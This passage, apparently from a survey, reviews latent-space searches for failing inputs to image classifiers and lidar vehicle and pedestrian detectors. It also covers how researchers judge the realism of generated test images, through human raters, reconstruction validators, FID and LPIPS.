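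Human raters said 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. The penalty on pixel distance probably helped, because it discourages changes to the object. However, GIFTbench's figure comes from only four images, two of pizza and two of teddy bears, while the other methods had 20 each. HyNeA also used a newer diffusion model than GIFTbench's Stable Diffusion 1.5. The experiment supports HyNeA as a complete system, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search.

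HyNeA can also test object detectors. On generated road scenes, it changed the class of all five of the most confident detections by the widely used YOLOv8 detector, while GIFTbench changed 72% of them. But the human raters saw only ImageNet images, so nobody checked whether the vehicles in these scenes were still recognisable.

### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

Because a search looks for atypical images, the share that fail depends on the search's settings. Speth and colleagues got failure rates from 0% to 97% on the same classifier. When each number in the latent code could move by at most 0.5, 78% of images failed after 40 steps. Raising the limit to 1 increased this to 97%. With ten steps, both limits gave 67%, because ten steps of 0.05 can't move a number further than 0.5.

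Even a search with no guidance would look successful if it tried enough images. In 250 rounds, the genetic search can create up to 3,760 different codes from one seed: the first 25, then 15 new ones in each later round. Suppose a classifier gets 99.9% of a seed's variations right. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding at least one error would be

1 − 0.999³⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 98%.

So a failure from nearly every seed is compatible with very high accuracy on the same variations.

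Searches can still help compare classifiers if the settings are the same, but they may distort the size of the difference. In Speth and colleagues' tests, the first classifier failed about 1.7 times as often as the second under the search, and about 4.5 times as often on random codes. A tester who wants a failure rate should use random codes and report the search results separately.

*ATLAS-AL* (2026) tries to map the whole set of failing codes within a limited distance of the prior's mean, instead of returning single failures. In principle, a tester could use such a map to estimate how much of the prior's probability falls in the failing region, which would give a failure rate for the generator's images if the map were accurate and the images kept their class.

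### Why searches find changed labels

A search's score is the same whether the classifier misreads an image or correctly recognises that its class has changed.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 variations of a seed have changed class, and that the classifier reads those 10 correctly but misreads 10 of the other 990. If its outputs are compared with the seed's label, all 20 count as failures, but only half are genuine. If a better classifier misreads only 1 of the 990, just 1 apparent failure in 11 is genuine. For the same variations, better classifiers therefore have a larger share of false failures. A search can make this worse. As a 5 turns into a 6, a good classifier becomes steadily less confident in "5", so a search that follows falling confidence can lead to a real 6.

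The human studies show that generated inputs often no longer belong to the seed's class. With the VAE and large steps on MNIST, people recognised a digit in 73 of the 99 failures, but in 37 of those it was not the seed's digit. For Mimicry's house numbers, people recognised the original digit in 24% of judgements and the target digit in 32.5%. Giving the generator a class label does not prevent this. With large steps, only 23 of the GAN's 71 valid teddy-bear failures still looked like teddy bears.

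Some apparent label changes may reflect the raters' limited knowledge. For Mimicry's ImageNet tests, raters recognised the original class in only 19% of judgements and the target class in 6%. But the ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people can't tell apart even in a good photograph.

It is also hard to tell how many of the class changes the search caused. Maryam and colleagues asked people only about images the classifier had got wrong. If they had also included random variations made with the same step sizes, they could have compared how often each group changed class. A tester can add this control with little extra work, since the generator is already running and people are labelling images.

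Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign that the classifier is unstable near the seed, not as proof of an error. Their second test gives the same image to two classifiers and records a failure if they disagree. If the image has one correct label, at least one classifier must be wrong, even if that label differs from the seed's. However, the test misses cases where both classifiers make the same error, and a person still has to decide which classifier is wrong and whether the image has a clear label.

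## How are 3D objects varied through a latent space?

The same kinds of search work on 3D objects if the generator turns each code into a shape. Researchers mainly use these searches to test systems that rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Many self-driving cars use lidar to detect vehicles and pedestrians. Each reflection gives the 3D coordinates of one point on a surface, and the list of these points is called a point cloud.

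### Arithmetic with chairs and cars

Point clouds are hard to edit directly because their points come in no particular order. Averaging the points of two cars in the order they are listed, for example, does not give a car halfway between the two. In *Learning Representations and Generative Models for 3D Point Clouds*, Achlioptas, Diamanti and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder that avoids this problem. Its encoder processes each of 2,048 points separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points, so their order does not affect the resulting 128-number code. The decoder turns this code back into 2,048 points.

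Blending two codes gave recognisable intermediate shapes, even between a bench and a sofa. Achlioptas and colleagues could also add or remove a part:

z' = z + (m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ is the average code of chairs with armrests and m₀ is the average code of chairs without. Decoding z' gave armrests to a chair that had none. Similar sums made cars look more like convertibles and removed the handle from a mug.

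As with faces, properties that occur together in the training data also change together. Chairs with armrests were on average 13% shorter than chairs without them, and adding armrests to a chair made it shorter too.

A plain autoencoder has no prior, so to generate new shapes, Achlioptas and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the codes of their training shapes. Mixtures that let the numbers in a code vary together worked much better than mixtures that treated them as independent. A tester who adds independent noise to each number may therefore create combinations that no real chair has, even if every number stays within its usual range.

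### Failures that survive a filter

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ShapeAdv*, used autoencoders of this kind to look for shapes that a classifier gets wrong. They tested PointNet, an early network for point clouds, on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. PointNet classifies 88.7% of the test objects correctly. Starting from an object's code, the search minimises

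L_adv(x') + λD,

where x' is the decoded shape and L_adv is the lead that the correct class still has over its strongest rival, which counts as zero once the classifier errs. (The search can also aim for a chosen wrong class.) D is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The three variants of ShapeAdv differ in how they measure D. One uses the straight-line distance between the old and new codes. Another uses the Chamfer distance between the old and new point clouds, which averages the squared distance from each point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. The exemplar-guided variant averages the Chamfer distances to the original and to similar training objects from the same category, so that the result should resemble all of them. This variant removed the arms from a chair when guided by an armless one, and PointNet no longer recognised the result as a chair.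 Lee and colleagues also tried allowing only weighted averages of the original and exemplar codes, but this was not very effective.

All three variants found a failure for every object, as did earlier methods that shift single points or add single points, clusters or small objects. Lee and colleagues therefore compared how many failures remained after a defence cleaned the point cloud. One defence deletes outliers (points unusually far from their nearest neighbours), and another passes the cloud through an autoencoder.

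They also compared a plain decoder, which outputs all the points at once, with AtlasNet, which bends flat patches into a surface and preserves more detail. The table lists the results for searches targeting a chosen wrong class, ordered by the size of the change.

| Change | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻³) | Success after outlier removal | Success after plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points | 0.09 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
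| Shifted points | 0.15 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| AtlasNet, Chamfer penalty | 3.15 | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| AtlasNet, code penalty | 4.29 | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain decoder, Chamfer penalty | 4.55 | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| Plain decoder, code penalty | 8.56 | 34.4% | 24.7% |
| Added objects | 12.16 | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Added clusters | 17.60 | 63.5% | 53.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that latent changes are harder to defend against than single-point changes. But the share of changes that survive a defense rises almost steadily with their size, whichever method produced them. The most successful latent change was 57 times as large as the single-point changes, so we can't tell from the table whether it succeeded because it used a latent space or because it changed the object more.

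Transfer to other classifiers has a similar complication. With the plain decoder and the code penalty, 24.7% of the shapes found with PointNet also fooled a newer network, PointNet++, compared with 3.9% of those made by shifting points. But passing unaltered objects through the same autoencoder lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ from 92.7% to 85.0%, so imperfect reconstruction alone may account for nearly a third of the transferred failures. The exemplar-guided shapes transferred less often (13.5%) than those made with the Chamfer penalty (16.6%), although they differed more from the originals. Perhaps the exemplars kept the shapes more typical of their class.

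Transfer between classifiers does not require a realistic shape either. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas et al., 2019) moved individual points by no more than a fixed distance, but required the classifier to fail on both the altered cloud and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This raised transfer by up to 40% over earlier point-shifting methods. The autoencoder helped to find the changes, but the test input was still a cloud of individually displaced points.

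### Placing an altered car in a lidar scan

ModelNet40 objects are complete and stand alone, but a real lidar records only the side of a car that faces it, and the car hides whatever is behind it. In *SHIFT3D*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) accounted for both effects when they tested vehicle detectors at the self-driving company Cruise.

Chen and colleagues used a generator called DeepSDF, which represents a shape by a signed distance function, g(z, x). For a code z of 256 numbers and a position x in space, g is zero on the object's surface, negative inside it and positive outside. Different codes give different shapes, so one network can represent many cars. Chen and colleagues trained DeepSDF on computer models of cars and started from five of them: a coupe, a sports car, an SUV, a convertible and a beach wagon. Six more numbers, the pose, gave each car's position and orientation.

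To insert the car into a recorded scan, the program draws a line from the sensor to each recorded point and checks g along it in steps of at most 10 centimetres. If the line enters the car, the car would have blocked that laser beam, so the program moves the point to where the beam first meets the car's surface. The other points don't move. The resulting scan has points on the side of the car facing the sensor and none in the area hidden behind it.

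The placement rules prevent the car from overlapping objects already in the scene and require it to touch the ground. (As printed, the contact rule requires some recorded point to be farther than a small tolerance from the car's surface, which nearly any placement satisfies. The intended rule is presumably that some point must be within that tolerance.) A car must also receive at least 300 lidar points, which excludes most distant or largely hidden vehicles.

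The search then makes the car harder to detect. A detector proposes boxes, each with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The loss is

L(z) = −Σ IoU · log(1 − p) + λ‖z − z₀‖²,

where IoU is the share of the combined area that a proposed box and the car's true box have in common, and z₀ is the original code. The first term is large when the detector is confident about a box in the right place. The second discourages the shape from moving far from the original.

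The surface equation g(z, x) = 0 makes it possible to calculate which way to change the code. A lidar point can only slide along its beam, and it has to stay on the surface when the shape changes. If k is the point's distance from the sensor and e is the direction of the beam, it follows that

dk/dz = −(∂g/∂z) / (e · ∂g/∂x).

The program multiplies this by the change in the loss as the point slides along the beam, adds up the results for all points on the car, and takes a small step in z that lowers the loss. It then inserts the new car and repeats, 40 times in all. The calculation for a change of pose is similar. The formula leaves out beams that start or stop hitting the car as its outline changes, but each new insertion accounts for them.

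### Results on the Waymo scans

Chen and colleagues used 500 scans from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars. They inserted each car 15 to 50 metres from the sensor and tested two detectors: PointPillars, which divides the scene into vertical columns, and SST, a more accurate transformer. For each detector, they plotted the share of inserted cars detected against the confidence threshold and measured the area under the curve. This area equals the average confidence of the best box near each car, counting a missing box as zero.

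| Vehicle | PointPillars, original | PointPillars, random change | PointPillars, SHIFT3D | SST, original | SST, SHIFT3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.812 | 0.533 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.817 | 0.524 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.743 | 0.471 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.726 | 0.448 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.830 | 0.585 |

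A random change of the same length in latent space had little effect, so the direction of the change mattered. The altered cars usually still produced a detection, but PointPillars' average confidence fell from 0.75 for the originals to 0.46. Many of the altered cars would therefore be missed at a strict threshold and detected at a lenient one. Cars with a lower chassis were among those that often fooled the detector.

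The failures did not depend on one exact code. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the code raised the coupe's score only from 0.466 to 0.469. Chen and colleagues describe this noise as about 5% of the average distance between the original and altered codes, but that understates its size. In 256 dimensions the noise has a length of about 0.16, roughly 80% of that distance.

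The experimenters also placed each shape in ten other scans with random rotations, and confidence was lower than for the original car at every distance and direction they tried. Shapes found using SST lowered the average PointPillars score from 0.75 to 0.55, about two thirds of the reduction from shapes found using PointPillars itself.

Changing the pose instead of the shape had a smaller effect, and the poses transferred poorly between detectors. Poses found with PointPillars reduced PointPillars' score to 0.57, but poses found with SST reduced it only to 0.68, almost the same as random poses did. Detectors tended to fail when the car stood close to trees, fences or other vehicles.

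In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues briefly retrained the PointPillars detector on 2,000 scans containing altered cars. On 500 other scans, its score for altered cars rose from 0.482 to 0.514, but its score for the unaltered cars also rose, from 0.751 to 0.774. The detector may therefore have learned mainly to recognise inserted cars, whatever their shape. Retraining on unaltered inserted cars would have tested this. Bird's-eye-view average precision on ordinary Waymo vehicles hardly changed, rising from 82.3% to 82.6%.

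### Could it exist, and would a lidar record it?

A lidar input is realistic only if the object exists or could be built, and the sensor would record it as the test assumes. Many hand-designed 3D tests do not try to meet either condition. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual ones, which alter the digital point cloud without changing the physical scene. They shift points slightly, add a few artificial points, or repeatedly remove the point that matters most to the detector, recalculating the points' importance after each removal.

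Beam geometry makes some of these changes less realistic than others. A point that moves sideways usually no longer lies on any beam the sensor sent out, and an added point may lie behind a solid surface. Missing points are more realistic, because sensor noise and some materials cause lidars to lose reflections, but random loss would rarely remove exactly the most important points. Point changes make more sense as a model of sabotage, since an attacker with a laser can create false reflections or suppress real ones. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a test framework for lidar systems, still offers shifted, removed and injected points for testing detectors, along with a search that needs no access to the detector's internals.

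SHIFT3D only partly reproduces how lidar beams would hit an inserted car. It uses only beams that returned a reflection in the original scan. This leaves out beams that passed into open sky, so the upper part of the car may receive too few points. It also treats every beam the car blocks as returning a reflection, though dark paint or glass may not return one.

To check the altered shapes, Chen and colleagues looked for similar real vehicles. They used DeepSDF to reconstruct 8,000 vehicles from the Waymo scans. They searched only ten directions in latent space because searching over all 256 numbers in the latent code gave unrealistic shapes. For each altered car, they took the reconstruction with the nearest code. These real vehicles scored lower than the unaltered starting cars, which suggests that the search found a weakness that also affects vehicles on the road. In the published examples,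 confidence for an SUV fell from 0.41 to 0.07 when its nearest real match replaced it, but confidence for a sports car fell only from 0.91 to 0.82.

The evidence is weaker than it seems because some matches looked quite different from the altered cars. The distance limit was loose, excluding only matches at least as far away as a code of all zeros. The matches were also not compared with randomly chosen real vehicles, which might have scored lower than the five clean computer models too.

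*Adv3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, includes a better comparison with existing vehicles. It alters the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead in recorded highway scenes and simulates the whole drive, including how the scene changes as the self-driving system reacts. Its latent code is simpler than DeepSDF's, and each number in it must stay within the range found in a collection of vehicle models. Across 100 scenes, the search lowered the detector's average precision from 88.2% to 80.1%.

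In one scene where the search worked especially well, average precision fell from 98.7% to 50.3%. Moving the corners of the vehicle's surface mesh directly did similar damage only when they could move by up to a metre, which produced shapes that plainly were not vehicles. On a measure of how far the shapes departed from real ones, where 0 means no difference, the latent change scored 0.175 and the direct mesh change 0.796. But when the experimenters tried all 746 vehicles in their library, one reduced precision to 52.7%, making it almost as hard to detect as the optimised shape. The latent search found a comparable failure in 100 attempts, so in this scene it mostly saved computing time. Some of the other shapes it found had artefacts or oblong wheels.

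### Newer generators

3D shape generators have advanced since these studies. The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) describes LION, which runs a diffusion model on the latent codes of point clouds, and Direct3D, which turns a picture into a 3D shape in a similar way. Tests have changed more slowly, and recent ones often produce shapes whose class is unclear.

In *NoPain*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) used two point-cloud generators, PointFlow and a diffusion model. Their method looks for gaps between distinct groups of training codes and blends a shape's code with one from across a gap, without using a classifier. With the diffusion model, it took about 0.03 seconds per shape, and four ModelNet40 classifiers misclassified between 83% and 100% of the results. *NoPain* explains that such blends can belong to mixed categories and look partly unnatural. When several classifiers misclassify the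 same shape, the reason may therefore be only that it has no clear label. Human labels and the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered reconstructions would help to settle this, but the comparison includes neither.

The same doubt applies to *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which steers a diffusion model with codes from other classes and reports a success rate of about 90%. It limits the change with a version of the Chamfer distance that accounts for how densely the points lie. This improves on the ordinary Chamfer distance, which *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025) found unreliable as a measure of quality because it can miss defects in a shape. That paper also proposes comparing the directions in which the surfaces face. The low Chamfer distances that ShapeAdv and *NoPain* report are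 therefore poor evidence that their shapes are plausible.

Huang (2026) notes in *ARAPDiffusion* that even better generators still often stretch or distort bodies unnaturally, either because the decoder produces bad geometry from a code or because the generative model draws codes from the wrong regions. The paper proposes penalising distortion at the codes the generator draws, which improved human, animal and bone shapes. A search for failures may try quite different codes, where this training does less to prevent distortion.

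The most direct method is to generate the 3D object itself. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-3D generator to look for pedestrians that a lidar detector would miss. They varied a short description, such as "a person holding an umbrella on the head", by adjusting the weights of different verbs, objects and positions in the text encoder's latent space. They restricted the objects to 13 real props so that people could recreate the results.

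On a test field, volunteers walked towards a parked car fitted with a 128-beam lidar, one of them carrying the props. Six detectors, all retrained on recordings that included real scans, missed the person carrying the props in 82% to 91% of cases. With a coarser 32-beam lidar, they missed that person in 91% to 96% of cases. The scans came from a real sensor and definitely contained a person.

Simulations suggest that most of the effect came from the props themselves rather than from optimising the descriptions. Averaged over the six detectors, randomly chosen descriptions hid the pedestrian in 71% of cases, compared with 88% for the optimised ones. A freer latent search reached 78%, but *OBJVanish* describes the resulting shapes as impractical to build. In a separate simulation, a plain cube placed over the torso hid the pedestrian 80% of the time, so a hand-designed change can come close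 to an optimised one when it covers the part of the body the detectors rely on.

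## How realistic do people and automatic measures find the results?

A lidar scan of a volunteer carrying a box is realistic because a real sensor recorded it, but a generated image may not be, so testers have to check. They can show the image to people, which is slow and expensive, or calculate a score, which costs less but may not measure what the tester needs to know. People's answers also depend on whether the tester asks if the image shows a digit at all, still shows the seed's digit, or looks like a photograph.

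### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that generate failing inputs. Two change pixels. DeepXplore brightens, darkens or partly covers the picture, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad changes the latent code one number at a time, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, changes its control points and turns the drawing back into pixels.

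Each program produced 100 failures on MNIST's handwritten digits and 100 on SVHN's house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 on ImageNet. DeepJanus was not run there because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to turn complex photographs into drawings. Every digit test started from a 5 and every ImageNet test from a pizza. Two of the 220 crowd workers judged each image, and each worker either chose a class or marked the image as invalid.

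In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of images that people found valid, excluding images on which the two assessors disagreed. The second is the share of those valid images that still showed the seed's class.

| Program | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
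| Sinvad | latent code | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | generator's first layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | vector drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

On MNIST, Sinvad and DLFuzz both have a perfect validity score, but people still saw a 5 in 99% of DLFuzz's valid images and in only 58% of Sinvad's. On house numbers, Sinvad had the second-highest validity of the five. The assessors agreed that 67 of its 100 failures were valid, but only about 6 of those kept their label of 5. In the other 61, the classifier may have been right to give a different answer.

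DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprisingly low, because its noise is meant to be nearly invisible and should hardly ever turn a 5 into another digit. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have misread many of them even without the noise. The assessors did not rate the unaltered seeds, so we don't know how often this happens. Until someone measures it, the gap between Sinvad's 9% and DLFuzz's 50% is better evidence against Sinvad than the 9% alone.

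Leaving out disagreements also raises the validity figures, because the images that two assessors disagree about are probably the least clear. On house numbers, the assessors disagreed about 24% to 32% of each program's images. Maryam and colleagues counted such images as invalid. Under that rule, Sinvad's validity on house numbers would be 67% instead of 90%.

The ImageNet results are based on very few images. The assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images. Its 60% is 6 of those 10, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Even Feature Perturbations' score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 83%.

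Both programs used the same generator, BigGAN, so the generator can't explain the difference between them, if that difference is real. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range observed during training, while Sinvad does not. Sinvad's basic step adds a number drawn from a standard normal distribution to one entry of the latent code without shrinking the others, so repeated steps tend to give the code a larger norm than is typical of codes drawn from the prior.

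### When confusing people is the aim

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) presented *SINVAD* as a way to search only among plausible images, and wanted some of those images to be ambiguous. They ran the same search on raw pixels and on the latent codes of a VAE, with the same target score, and judged the results by eye. The pixel search ended in something like television static, and the latent search ended in a picture resembling a digit.

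Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) followed this up with a large human study in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, but did not ask people how realistic the images looked. They reasoned that a search over pixels can confuse a classifier with a pattern that people ignore, whereas a search limited to realistic images must produce an ambiguous image to confuse a good classifier. If so, images from the second kind of search should confuse people too.

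They took 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. From each seed, Sinvad and two pixel-level attacks, FGSM and C&W, produced images close to the point where the classifier switches between the same two classes. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

5 − |target score − source score|,

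where the source is the seed's class and the target is the other one. A clear 7 that scores 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9 has a confusion score of 1. An image that scores 3 for both has the maximum, 5.

Among the three altered images and the original seed, Sinvad's image was the most confusing for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the EMNIST seeds. People also took longer over its digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for real ones. The difference in confusion between Sinvad and FGSM, the next most confusing method, was statistically significant but small to medium.

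Static would also confuse people, so Kang and colleagues added the two ratings and called the sum acceptability. Sinvad's MNIST images averaged 6.12 and real digits 6.24, a difference that was not significant. But the sum doesn't distinguish a good digit from a poor one. A perfectly clear 7 scores 5 + 1 = 6, and a vague mark halfway between a 7 and a 9 also scores 6, from 3 + 3. The result does rule out static, which would score about 1 + 1 = 2.

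The study supports the claim that Sinvad's changes affect what people see. This also explains why Sinvad preserves labels poorly, because a search towards the border between two digits will often cross it. Sometimes the autoencoder changes the label without any search. When Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded an unusual 7, VAEs with very small codes returned a 3, a 4 or a 9.

### Validators based on reconstruction

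Since human checks are expensive, testers want a program that discards invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE should reconstruct images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so both validators treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is invalid.

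The two validators set the cut-off differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images and sets the cut-off at the error that only a chosen fraction of them should exceed (1 in 10,000 in this study). DAIV's decoder gives a mean and a spread for each pixel, from which DAIV calculates how faithful the reconstruction is. It then picks the cut-off that best separates the training images from a collection of images known to be invalid, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier.

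On images where the two assessors agreed, the validators matched their verdict in 78% of cases, averaged over the two validators and three tasks. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but accepting every image would have scored about 88%, averaged the same way, because the assessors found most of the images valid.

Both validators accepted all 26 of the images from the two latent programs that people rejected. The invalid images that the validators did catch came from DeepXplore and DeepJanus. This is unsurprising because a latent program's generator and the validator's VAE learn from similar images, so the VAE has probably learned to reconstruct whatever the generator has learned to draw.

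The problem is clearest on ImageNet, whose photographs are so varied that a VAE trained on them learns to reconstruct nearly any combination of edges, colours and textures. Some of Sinvad's pictures were patchworks of unrelated elements in which people saw no real object, but each small patch resembled ones the VAE had learned to reconstruct. Both validators accepted every ImageNet image from every program, so their 87% agreement with people on this task is just the share of images that people accepted too. DAIV also had no cut-off that separated its valid and invalid collections well, because the invalid images were celebrity faces, which are real photographs with many of the same local features as ImageNet's.

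The validators also rejected images that people accepted. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted, because the noise made the background slightly off black, while every MNIST training image has a pure black background. DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, though people recognised a number in 46 of the 76 they agreed on. Such validators measure resemblance to the training images, which is a poor measure of validity when a test is meant to go beyond those images. They also don't check whether an image still matches its label, since a 5 that has become a perfect 1 still resembles the training images.

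Validators can do better if they learn from human judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trained a validator on images that people had labelled valid or invalid. It used active learning, in which the program chooses the images for people to label. It also tested how well 13 image-comparison measures predicted validity. Pixel-level measures and measures based on a network's features were both useful, and they mostly contributed different information. CNS-Bench's filter, which also compares images with captions, can detect when an image no longer matches its label too.

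### Acceptance and variety

A tester can also try to generate better images by using truncation, which pulls each code towards the average. This should make images more typical and therefore more acceptable. Merabishvili and colleagues measured how much truncation reduces variety. For each truncation setting, they searched until they had 25 failures. Two assessors then saw each image with the name of its original class and judged whether it was a valid example of that class, so a yes meant that the image was valid and had kept its label.

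| MNIST, style mixing | Seeds tried | Accepted, of 25 | Variety (LPIPS) | "Fault rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.18% |
| ψ = 0.9 | 518 | 12 | 0.224 | 2.31% |
| ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 0.215 | 3.47% |
| ψ = 0.7 | 549 | 14 | 0.190 | 2.55% |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.39% |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.79% |
| Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 9.31% |

With truncation at ψ = 0.6, the assessors accepted 20 of the 25 failures, compared with 11 without truncation. Variety, measured by how different the accepted images looked from one another, fell by about a fifth. The gain is large enough that chance is not an obvious explanation, but 0.6 is only the best of the settings tried, and 25 images per setting are too few to locate the best value precisely. On CIFAR-10, accepted failures rose only from 13 to 17. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of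 clothes, the assessors accepted 23 even without truncation.

The "fault rate" in the last column is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of seeds tried, for example 11/504 = 2.18%. It measures how productive the search is, not the share of images that the classifier gets wrong. It doubles between no truncation and ψ = 0.6 mainly because people accepted more of the failures, since the number of seeds needed to find 25 failures fell by only a tenth.

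The adaptive method lowers ψ separately for each seed, and only as far as necessary. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds and produced the most varied accepted images, which suggests that much of the loss of variety comes from truncating seeds that didn't need it. But on CIFAR-10 it produced no more accepted failures than the search without truncation and needed almost as many seeds.

In every setting, a seed qualifies only if the classifier under test assigns it the right class with enough confidence. This removes badly generated images, but it also removes good images that the classifier misclassifies from the start, which are failures a tester would want to know about.

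### FID and LPIPS

The two scores that appear in nearly every paper on generated images do not measure whether a single image is realistic, though testers often treat both as measures of realism.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. A network trained to classify photographs converts each image into a list of features. If the features of the real set have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and those of the generated set have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

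FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower score means that the two sets are more alike.

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a feature is 1 for half of the real images and 3 for the other half, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator whose images followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would score a perfect 0, although many of its images would lie between the two real groups. A test generator that blends classes can produce such in-between images.

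FID also ignores labels, so swapping the labels on all the generated 5s and 6s would not change it. No single FID score counts as realistic for every dataset. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* that randomly splitting a real dataset in two and comparing the halves gives a different FID for handwritten digits than for faces, though in both cases the halves come from the same source.

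The choice of reference set matters even more for distribution-shift tests. A thousand flawless pictures of dogs in snow would have a poor FID against ordinary dog photographs, because the two sets are meant to differ. The pictures should be compared with real photographs of dogs in snow, but a tester who had enough of those might not need the generator.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images x and y. It passes both through a trained network and compares the features at several layers:

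LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ mean ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y))‖².

Here Fₗ is the list of features that layer l gives at each position in the image, scaled to unit length, and the mean is over all positions. The symbol ⊙ means each feature has its own weight from wₗ. Researchers fitted these weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original.

LPIPS estimates how different two images look. It doesn't measure whether either is realistic; two pictures of static, for example, can be very similar. It also doesn't reliably show whether the label has changed. A short stroke that closes the lower half of a 5 turns it into a 6 but changes little of the image, and a new background can change most of an image without changing the object.

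Testers take a low LPIPS value between a seed and its altered version as a sign of a small change, and a high value between different tests as a sign of variety. Broken images can also differ greatly from one another, so Merabishvili and colleagues measure variety only among images that people have accepted. They describe LPIPS as only an approximation of similarity in meaning. It may be particularly rough for MNIST, because the LPIPS network was trained on colour photographs rather than small grey digits.

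### Telling real from generated

A stricter check is to train a classifier to separate real images from generated ones. If the two sets had the same distribution, the classifier would be right only half the time on images held out from training. Rafi and colleagues trained a new classifier for each generator, using digits, faces and ImageNet photographs, and found that the classifiers separated the original images from the generated ones almost perfectly.

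They then removed information from both sets to find out where the difference lay. After they shrank faces from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, a classifier still identified 99.8% of real and StyleGAN2 faces correctly. Accuracy was 86% at 16 by 16 pixels, 96% with only a 4 by 4 pixel patch from the centre of the full-size picture, and 78% with only the positions of 68 facial landmarks. It approached 50% only when little of the face remained. As a control on the digits, they also trained classifiers to separate two random halves of the real images, and those classifiers stayed at chance.

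The generators are mostly older ones, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a 2023 version of Midjourney, so the figures may not hold for current systems. But nearly all the generators in the testing literature are at least as old, and the assumption that G(z) follows the distribution of real images is false for them.

Their individual images may still be plausible. Rafi and colleagues also found that a classifier could tell MNIST digits from imperceptibly blurred copies with more than 90% accuracy. When they reduced each ImageNet photograph and each Stable Diffusion picture to a single pixel, which leaves only the average colour, a classifier was still right about 68% of the time. No single average colour is unrealistic, but the two sets contain different proportions of colours, as photographs from two countries might.

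People find the task much harder. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Each person saw real photographs and faces from one generator, either one at a time or in pairs of one real and one generated face. For each generator, the table gives the share of correct answers before participants received any training, averaged over everyone who saw its faces. Guessing would give 50%.

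| Generator | Year | Single image | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD (a GAN) | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

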